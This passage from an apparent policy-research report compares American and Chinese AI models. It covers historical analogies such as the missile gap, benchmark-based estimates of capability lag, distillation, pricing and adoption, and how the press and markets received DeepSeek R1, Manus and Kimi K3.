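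It also gave Eisenhower a reason to restrain some projects. Roland and Shiman describe the early ARPA as a check on the armed services' enthusiasm for new technology. The army, for example, proposed a base on the Moon on the principle that soldiers should take the high ground. ARPA's job was to fund the ideas that deserved it and stop the rest. Over the following decade its staff, who preferred promoting good technology to rejecting bad, turned it into the agency that later funded Strategic Computing.

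### The missile gap

After Sputnik, American politicians feared that the Soviet Union would soon have many more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many it would have. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists their 1960 estimates of how many would be on launchers.

| Source of the estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
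|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

By September 1961, after satellites had photographed more of the country, US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 ICBMs, according to the encyclopaedia article *Missile gap*. The true number may have been four, the total number of first-generation ICBMs the Soviet Union ever deployed at Plesetsk, north of Moscow, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

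The Air Force, which stood to operate most of the new American missiles, had the highest estimates. In September 1961, its intelligence chief still thought the Soviet Union probably had about 50 launchers. One reason he gave in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) was that Soviet foreign policy was aggressive, so the Soviet Union probably had the missiles to back it up. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately, so the evidence alone does not explain the American error.

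The missile gap was also based on an uneven comparison. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that it compared the missiles the United States had already scheduled with a forecast of what the Soviet Union would have. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes alarm about the gap mainly to the impression made by real Soviet missile tests and space flights, starting in the summer of 1957.

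The effect on procurement is harder to establish. Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, said in February 1961 that he saw no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. The next month President Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for more submarines armed with Polaris missiles and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. The United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. McNamara said in 1967 that it would have built fewer with better information about Soviet plans. The political scientist Desmond Ball, who studied these decisions, put more weight on bargaining between the administration, the Air Force and Congress.

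Both explanations may be partly right. Fear of a Soviet lead helped start the build-up, and by the time the fear had faded, the programmes had their own supporters. In a later State Department document, American analysts put Soviet launchers in mid-1964 at 205 to 235, a little over half the number the CIA had expected a year earlier. Soviet leaders greatly expanded their force in the second half of the decade, so the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead may have contributed to an actual arms race.

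### Testing for a race with data

When two companies increase their research budgets together, they may be reacting to each other, as in patent-race theory, or both may be reacting to the same scientific discovery.

*Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used internal data from ten large drug companies, broken down by research programme, to test whether companies matched each other's spending. After allowing for events that affected all the companies, their investments were only weakly correlated. Cockburn and Henderson also checked whether a rival's success made a company's own research less productive, as it would if the winner took the only prize. Instead, companies did better when their rivals did better, which they interpret as a sign that knowledge spreads between competitors.

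Cockburn and Henderson reject only the more extreme picture of companies wasting money in a tit-for-tat contest, because strategic rivals can in theory behave in many ways, including some that leave little correlation in their spending. Four drug companies helped to fund the study. If AI developers benefit from rivals' research as drug companies do, a strong Chinese model could threaten American developers' sales but also make them more productive, especially if its developer publishes the weights and methods.

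Researchers have run similar tests on military budgets, often starting from Richardson's equations. The researchers estimate how much a country's spending depends on its rival's recent spending, its own spending the year before, and domestic conditions such as elections and economic growth. The results are mixed. In a 1981 study of the United States, the Soviet Union and China, Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward found that domestic politics and economics explained military spending better than rivalry did. Later researchers found clearer signs that India and Pakistan reacted to each other's spending, but less consistent signs for Greece and Turkey.

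Weak results in these tests do not show that governments ignore their rivals. A country has only one budget a year, so there are few data points. Governments may react to a rival's new weapon rather than its total spending, or they may act on what they expect a rival to do and so appear to move first. Soviet spending figures were also mostly Western estimates.

### Differences from AI today

In the early 1980s the federal government paid for much of the country's advanced computer research, so Congress could respond to Japan by voting to fund more of it. Cooper complained that computer companies had "no inclination to do anything other than plod along", though Roland and Shiman think this was unfair because companies were already forming consortia. The complaint would not fit the leading American AI developers, which were spending heavily before R1 appeared. A foreign advance can do less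 to speed up an industry that is already moving fast, and the government has less direct control over the industry's pace than it did in the 1980s.

Japan's plan for the Fifth Generation project alarmed Americans, and a plan can be enough to frighten legislators, but the project never put the same competitive pressure on American prices as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Those companies released working models, and a cheap working model can take customers within weeks.

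Soviet launchers were large enough for analysts to look for them in satellite photographs, but AI capability is harder to measure. Open-weight models are easier to inspect than a missile base was in 1960 because anyone can test them, but outsiders cannot test the models that a company keeps to itself. Better information may not end the argument. Cooper and Kahn judged the Japanese project correctly after seeing it, but they kept using the project to raise money.

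Governments can also take years to respond to a foreign advance. Kahn first approached Cooper more than two years before Congress passed the law that funded Strategic Computing, and the vehicle made its first demonstration run a year and a half after that. On the same timetable, Congress would not fund a programme prompted by R1 until early 2027.

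## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese agents

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report for V4 in April 2026, the model roughly matched American models that were two months old. A week later CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that V4 Pro, one of the two versions, was about eight months behind. An American developer who believed DeepSeek's benchmarks would have had much more reason to hurry than one who believed CAISI's estimate.

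Capability lag is the time between when one country reaches a level of measured capability and when another does. Estimates for Chinese models in 2026 range from just over one month to nine months, depending on the tests and how the analyst converts scores into time. Most of the agentic tests run a model in a standard harness, so they measure agentic models rather than agent products such as Manus. Many of the other tests are questions that don't require an agent.

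### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Only three of the nine test the model as an agent. In one, it solves security puzzles on practice systems, in SWE-Bench Verified it repairs faults that users reported in real software, and in PortBench it rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language.

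| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security puzzles (agentic) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (agentic) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (agentic) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Three mathematics tests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
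| CAISI's overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

A simple average of these percentages would depend heavily on how many easy tests CAISI happened to include. CAISI instead uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

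p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's capability. CAISI estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each domain equal weight. Since every task is on the same scale, CAISI can compare models that took partly different tests. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

In this formula, a given difference in score always multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same amount. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point difference roughly triples the odds, and a 400-point difference multiplies them by ten.

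Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead. Their odds of solving a task are therefore about 3 and 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 has a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. On a harder task that V4 solves one time in ten, their chances are 26% and 61%.

To express the score gap in months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date, then draws one line through the American models that set a national record and another through the Chinese models that did the same. The Chinese line runs roughly eight months behind. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

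The lag in months and the difference in level can change independently. If GPT-5 is at about 800 points, American models gained roughly 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6 and another 260 in the eleven weeks to GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the day before DeepSeek previewed V4. That release hardly affected the lag, because American models had reached V4's level the previous August, but it left V4 much further below the best American model on CAISI's list.

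### Objections to the eight months

Most of V4's shortfall against Opus 4.6 comes from three tests: the security puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The two models were about level in science and mathematics. Because the five domains count equally, those three tests account for about half the total weight of the nine tests V4 took. CAISI has not published PortBench, and the part of ARC-AGI-2 that it used is also unpublished.

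This is the main objection to the estimate. In the thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* on the technology forum Hacker News, a commenter uncharitably summarized the US government as having found that US models do best on tests that only the US government can run. The commenter added that testing agents is error-prone, so a tester who overlooks faults in the set-up for some models can tilt the results, and that a Chinese government tester might well reach the opposite conclusion. CAISI does have an institutional interest in the answer. Its parent agency, NIST, promised continued American leadership in AI when it announced CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025.

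CAISI replies that it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. Keeping tests secret also has a purpose, because developers can train on published ones, deliberately or not. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of a later Z.ai model, observes that many laboratories buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind, and that Z.ai's benchmark results directly affect its share price. The commenter's summary is also too sweeping, because a private foundation runs ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI drew its security puzzles from a university's training platform. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly, but outsiders still cannot check PortBench.

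DeepSeek claimed less for V4 than its benchmarks suggested. In its technical paper, the company placed the model about three to six months behind the best models, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The disagreement is therefore between a gap of three to six months and a gap of eight months, a difference that could easily come from using different tests.

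A single score also doesn't show how the gap varies by type of task. Opus 4.6 is ahead of V4 overall, but it scored one to five points lower on four of the nine tests. The eight-month gap is probably an average of a short lag in mathematics and science and a longer one in some agentic work.

CAISI gives every model the same token budget rather than the same dollar budget, so a cheaper model can't use its lower price to make more attempts. In later tests it also switched off some safeguards on American models. This makes sense for measuring what American developers can build, but the models their customers get refuse more requests.

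### Other government tests

CAISI had found the same weakness in agentic work in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot advertised for its long chains of tool calls. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. It beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, 93% to 92%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a security benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 74%. On SWE-Bench Verified, it scored 56%, compared with 55% for an earlier DeepSeek model and 67% for Opus 4, which was then six months old.

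CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In cybersecurity, it rated the model level with Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 44% for V4 Pro. CAISI had tried to get good results from GLM-5.2. For example, it used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

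The gap appears to have shrunk from eight months to six between April and June, at least partly, perhaps, because the tests differed. The results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly.

A longer agentic task gave a clearer result. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

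The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show how the models would fare against a well-protected company. K3's overall cyber score was also less certain than the others because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The comparison is still useful because Moonshot had published no cyber results of its own. K3 was close to the American frontier on Moonshot's own tests but well behind on a long task that Moonshot had not chosen.

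For someone defending a network, K3's one complete run may matter more than how far it trails the American models. Before the weights came out, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that publishing them would spread powerful AI beyond anyone's control. Once anyone can download a model, its capabilities matter for security even if better models exist.

The British institute has also estimated the lag directly. According to NDTV, it found GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. This is some evidence that the gap is narrowing, and according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the later K3 results are consistent with this.

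### Time horizons and repeated attempts

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons would be a natural way to compare agents, but the best-known measurements cover few Chinese models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, an American organisation that tests AI agents, includes DeepSeek's R1 and V3, some Qwen models and Kimi K2 Thinking. METR had added no later Chinese model by September 2026, so V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 are missing.

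METR says it has limited capacity and doesn't try to cover every release. For an open-weight model, it also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep METR's private tasks. Its current tasks also give unreliable results above 16 hours, which would make it hard to measure how far any Chinese model was behind the strongest American ones.

*Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used METR's older data to argue that a buyer could close the gap by running a cheap Chinese model more than once. If a model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt therefore has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. By this calculation, two runs of the Chinese model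 matched the American one in most of the comparisons and still cost less.

A reader objected that the attempts are not independent. The author rechecked the results for individual tasks and agreed that the method was flawed. Beyond a certain task length, Kimi K2 almost always failed where the American models could succeed, so more attempts would hardly have helped.

METR's figures for GPT-5 show that repeated attempts help less than they would if each attempt were independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, one attempt solves 50% of all the tasks and two attempts solve 58%, compared with 75% if the attempts were independent. More attempts can't raise the total above 67%.

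Repeated attempts also help only if someone can tell which one worked, which is easy for software with automatic tests but much harder for a market analysis. Cheap runs therefore probably narrow the gap in coding tasks that both models can sometimes do, but not in the long tasks where it is largest.

### Why the indexes disagree about Kimi K3

Several organisations combine many benchmarks into one index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses item response theory, as CAISI does, but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

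Epoch's other well-known figure is a four-month gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. This is the average since January in a May 2026 comparison by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. Although the strongest open-weight models in the 2026 data are Chinese, the seven-month and four-month figures don't show that the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, because they come from different comparisons over different periods.

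The four-month lag corresponds to 8 ECI points. But Epoch AI finds that the American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the frontier moves in jumps. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, and GPT-5 had come within two points of it more than eight months earlier. Counting from the next stronger model therefore gives a much shorter lag than counting from a slightly weaker one.

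Kimi K3's measured lag depends heavily on the choice of index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) measured the lag on two indexes, once against the nearest American models and once against a trend line.

| Index | Lag behind the nearest American models | Lag behind the American trend |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI (scaling01's own estimate for K3) | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

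Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers ECI for general capability. But when agents compete for customers, everyday usefulness is close to what those customers pay for. The shorter lag may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether American companies could lose coding customers to K3, while the longer lag may be more useful for judging a military or scientific lead.

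Scaling01 also estimates how long Chinese developers will need to reach the current American level. This lag matters more to a company deciding whether it has time for another month of safety testing. Assuming recent trends continue, scaling01's central estimates are that Chinese developers will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, about nine to eleven months after its release. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put K3 at least four months behind and most likely six. He thought the lag had shortened but that progress was now faster, so the difference in capability may not have shrunk.

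Rankings exaggerate small differences. K3 fell from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis within two months, but that did not mean it had become worse. If several companies release models that score a point or two higher, a rival can lose six places while staying almost as close to the top. A high rank can also hide a large gap. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on GLM-5.2, reports that the model came third on one agentic index, behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,587 points and Opus 4.8 with 1,356. GLM-5.2 was therefore at least 231 points behind the leader.

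By the autumn, different measures supported opposite headlines. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that on 5 October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the American lead at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. He used LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Converting a percentage lead into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising, and the percentage tends to shrink as the leaders approach 100. Even so, only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

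In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. A recent change to the index had added tests on which Chinese models did worse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the original K3 a score of 60 on an older version, but scores from different versions cannot show a trend. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The upper figure of nine months is Tom's Hardware's own guess at the gap if Chinese developers lose access to chips and to American models' outputs.

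### How distillation affects the meaning of a lag

If Chinese developers train partly on the outputs of American models, part of their lag is the time they need to copy. A four-month lag would then not be evidence that a developer could overtake its American rivals, or even keep pace without American models to learn from. Speeding up would also be a less effective response for American companies, because each new model would give their rivals something better to copy. Making copying harder might extend the American lead without faster research.

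It is unknown how much of the progress comes from distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the American allegations were still contested. In September Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to Claude. Such rerouting could not have inflated CAISI's results for V4 or GLM-5.2, because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran both models on servers it controlled.

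scaling01 looked for a sign of distillation in the speed of progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less computing power. But catching up may just be easier than leading, and the index consists of visible tasks that developers can train for. The comparison also picked out the two fastest Chinese companies. Scaling01 doesn't consider it a good estimate.

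K3's weakness in cybersecurity may be another sign of distillation, as The Decoder suggests. American companies block many cyber requests, which would leave fewer useful outputs to learn from. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into cybersecurity, and the government tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Cost, adoption and computing power

A cheap model can put pressure on American companies even if it is months behind. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar capability and price. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A comparison with a flagship American model would suggest a much larger advantage. The price per token can also be misleading, because some models use more tokens for the same work. GLM-5.3 and K3 had the same score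 on Artificial Analysis's tests, but GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and K3 cost $0.84.

Capability does not guarantee adoption either. In its first month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month. It had less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, although it beat gpt-oss on seven of CAISI's eight capability tests. Downloads are only a rough guide to lost American sales because they don't include people who use a model through its developer's website or through a paid API, which lets other software use the model.

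The American lead in computing power is much larger than the lead in scores. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored five ECI points lower. It estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which led Kimi K2 Thinking by little more than two points. Epoch labels both American figures speculative, but if they are even roughly right, extra computing power alone doesn't keep a rival far behind on benchmarks.

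Chip supply affects how many agents a country can run at once. If two countries had equally good coding agents but one had the chips to run ten times as many, that country would have an advantage that the indexes don't measure. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that advanced chips and memory are the main limit on Chinese AI, and that China's plentiful electricity can't make up for the shortage. Tom's Hardware lists 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second for Huawei's next AI chip, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. It also cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

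Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody she spoke to had a clear answer. Without one, a better estimate of the current lead may do little to change how much pressure American officials feel.

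## How foreign releases were received in the press, in markets and in surveys

Most people form an opinion of a Chinese model from headlines, download charts and share prices, long before CAISI has tested it. Later evidence has often contradicted these first impressions. The best-documented receptions are those of R1, Manus and Kimi K3. Of the three, only Manus is an agent product, although Moonshot sells K3 partly for running agents.

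### DeepSeek R1 and the fall in share prices

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved little until the following Monday. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its value on 27 January, or roughly $590 billion. Morningstar's index of the broad US market fell 1.45%, and *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) reported losses among other chipmakers and even utilities.

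Investors worried more about DeepSeek's low costs than its capabilities. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. It also said that training R1's base model cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research, though analysts soon doubted its claims. Taboga explains that if a leading model was that cheap to train and run, American companies might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. DeepSeek had published the training figure on 27 December, a month before the fall, so investors were probably reacting to the sudden attention as much as to new information.

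The fall in Nvidia's shares is poor evidence of a race. It suggests that investors expected fewer orders for Nvidia's chips, whereas they should have expected more if they mainly thought R1 would make American developers race harder.

Demand for chips did not fall. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Taboga attributes this to cheaper tokens, which led people to use more of them, and to reasoning models and agents, which needed more tokens for each task. The figures don't show how much R1 contributed, since American companies were already planning to spend heavily on data centres.

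The day after the sell-off, some investors on Wall Street thought the reaction was "overdone", according to *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025). By 11 March, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had quickly regained their losses, according to *China's Manus AI outpaces Western rivals* (Coulter, 2025), which gives no prices or dates. Amazon had little to regain, because its shares closed slightly up on 27 January.

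Economists separate an event's effect on a share price from ordinary market movements by calculating an abnormal return, the difference between the share's actual return and the return expected given the market's movement. Suppose a share normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market falls by 1.5%, the expected return is −2.25%, so a share that falls by 17% has an abnormal return of −14.75%. The method works less well for an event as large as the release of R1. The release probably pulled down the whole market, so subtracting the market's fall removes part of the release's effect.

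Event studies of R1's release found both losers and winners within the United States. A short conference paper, *DeepSeek R1's Breakthrough Impact on Semiconductor Markets*, reports a significant negative reaction in American chip shares. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, studied companies that might use generative AI. Those with high exposure to the technology before the release had abnormal returns that averaged 1.2 percentage points higher than those with low exposure. The gain was larger for companies that were short of finance or worried about keeping information private, which makes sense if a free model they could run themselves lowered their costs.

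A broader study, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), covers 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It ranks American companies by how closely their shares had followed AI use over the previous 13 weeks, then compares the top and bottom groups in the days around each release. The top group's shares did better on average. But because that average combines American and Chinese releases, it can't show whether investors react differently to the two. Choosing which date to use for a release is also a matter of judgement, and the study lists DeepSeek's R1 twice, on 20 and 27 January.

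### Manus in its first week

Citing its own results, Butterfly Effect claimed that Manus beat OpenAI's Deep Research on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an AI assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and using other tools. The preview was invitation-only, so few outsiders could check how the agent performed.

Early users disagreed about it. Fortune quoted Derya Unutmaz, a cancer researcher, who praised the quality of its work but found it slower than Deep Research. A software developer in Bangalore used it to build a website and a game, and said he had tried hundreds of AI tools and seen nothing like it. Others complained that it crashed or got facts wrong, and Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product". Axios noted that a TechCrunch reporter who tested it was also disappointed.

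On 10 March, four days after Manus launched, its chief scientist disclosed that it relied partly on Claude. The next day, Semafor's *New AI agent unveiled in the latest win for China* (2025) reported that Manus was reinforcing fears that Beijing was eclipsing the United States. The disclosure does not strictly contradict those fears, because a Chinese company could lead in agent products while buying its models from American companies. But a company whose product depends on Claude is Anthropic's customer, and Anthropic could in principle stop serving it.

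Some Americans saw an investment opportunity. According to Caixin Global's *AI Agents Trigger the Next Tech Battlefield in China* (2025), the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect that valued the company at $500 million. Bloomberg reported the deal in April, the month after the launch.

### Kimi K3 after the headlines

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that Kimi K3 had "reset the AI race overnight". Its main evidence was that K3 had come first for front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app) in a ranking by Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences. K3 had also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking and was priced 40% lower. But further down, the article cautioned that OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models on the way and that Moonshot might have trained K3 partly on Claude's outputs.

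A less dramatic estimate appeared on 17 July, the day after the launch. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who compared K3's agentic coding to that of the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. That implies a lag of roughly three and a half to six and a half months. Although he works for a competitor, Ball called K3 a "very good model". The same article reported that K3 cost $0.94 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, close to the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it used so many tokens.

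Other analysts thought the US lead had nearly gone. According to Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report on 18 July titled "China has caught up to the US in frontier AI". He put the gap at a few weeks. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post on 20 July, reported that the gap could narrow to "weeks". Four days later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability* (Shen, 2026) covered the joint British and American test that found K3 far behind in hacking. By then The Decoder had reported that K3 trailed badly in the hardest mathematics.

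These reports contradict one another less sharply than their headlines do. K3 was first in front-end coding and far behind in cybersecurity, and the first results to appear happened to come from tasks it did well. Anyone who made up their mind on 17 July would therefore have thought the United States was under more pressure than someone who waited a week would have. On 21 July, thezvi reported that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index put K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that score is right, K3 surprised the analysts who had not expected such a model until 2027, but it didn't show that China was progressing faster than before.

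thezvi also argued that many commentators want another "DeepSeek moment", some because they favour open models and others because they oppose AI regulation. This is his reading of their motives, but it could explain why people repeat the alarming version of events so readily. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world* still described the lead as "all but erased", in an article that also placed the April 2026 release of DeepSeek V4 in 2025. By 28 July Thorbecke, in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*, was describing panic in Washington and threats of sanctions. She thought Silicon Valley had drawn a different lesson, that the United States needed better open models of its own.

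The stock market reacted as strongly overall to K3 as to R1, but different companies lost value. The table gives price changes from Taboga, who measured them from 24 to 27 January 2025 for R1 and from 15 to 17 July 2026 for K3.

| Share or index | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | no data | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
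| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |

Chinese companies had by far the largest losses after K3's release. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it, and the company had no other large, established business. Alibaba and Tencent, which do, lost about 1%. Futures linked to the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%, but these trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few buyers and sellers can move the price. There was also so much other news that week that the size of any one fall is an unreliable measure of K3's effect. Still, the pattern fits Taboga's view that K3, which was priced close to American models, mainly threatened companies that sold similar models and little else. A Chinese release can therefore put more commercial pressure on Chinese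 start-ups than on American ones.

### Reception in Europe and China

In Europe, Manus prompted worry about falling behind the US and China. Greg Nieuwenhuys, a partner at an Amsterdam consulting firm, told Coulter that Europe had no agent project as autonomous as Manus and needed strong investment and government backing. His firm advises companies on AI strategy, so he has some interest in companies feeling they need one. European investors were calmer. Sebastian Hunte of the London firm AlbionVC said it was too early to tell what Manus meant for Europe's agent developers, though he expected it to put pressure on Mistral and Convergence. Yi Luo, who invests in start-ups, considered Manus an advance in product design, not "a fundamental tech leap" like DeepSeek.

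Coulter reported that investors had put more than €600 million into the sector in the first two months of 2025, over a third of the total for 2024. The investment may partly reflect DeepSeek, or a boom that was already under way. It can't have been a response to Manus, which appeared in March.

A year later, a foreign agent drew crowds in China. In March 2026, people in Beijing and Shenzhen queued for help installing OpenClaw, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed*. OpenClaw, built by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, uses software tools to carry out complicated tasks on a person's computer. About 50 people gathered on one day outside the offices of a mobile internet company in Beijing. One of them, a human resources manager named Sun Lei, said she was worried about falling behind in technology and hoped OpenClaw would help her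 find and screen résumés.

She feared her own skills would fall behind, and she responded by using the foreign product. Tencent did much the same when it integrated OpenClaw into WeChat, China's main messaging app. The authorities issued several warnings about data leaks, but interest did not fade. A country can evidently embrace a foreign agent without treating it as a national defeat, although this is easier when the developer is Austrian and the software can run on local models.

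Chinese companies had also built on American technology. Caixin Global reports that the Chinese design company Miaoduo used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 for its agent, and that Chinese developers adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Chinese coverage of China's own models could be more restrained than American coverage. On 18 July 2026, the business site TMTPost published a hands-on test of K3 under a headline that called it surprisingly strong but frustratingly slow. Two days later, the Beijing news site Qianlong presented American alarm as evidence of Chinese success, in an article with a headline taken from Axios that said American media were reporting that China had erased the American lead.

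Enthusiasm for agents seems to have helped sell Chinese models. The Associated Press linked agents such as OpenClaw to a surge in token use, and reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. Taboga's estimates from the same marketplace show that the shift came late. The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week R1 came out and 62% a year later, but only 23% by the week of 20 July 2026. Their volume still grew almost fortyfold between the first and last of those weeks, from 0.34 trillion tokens a week to 13.19 trillion.

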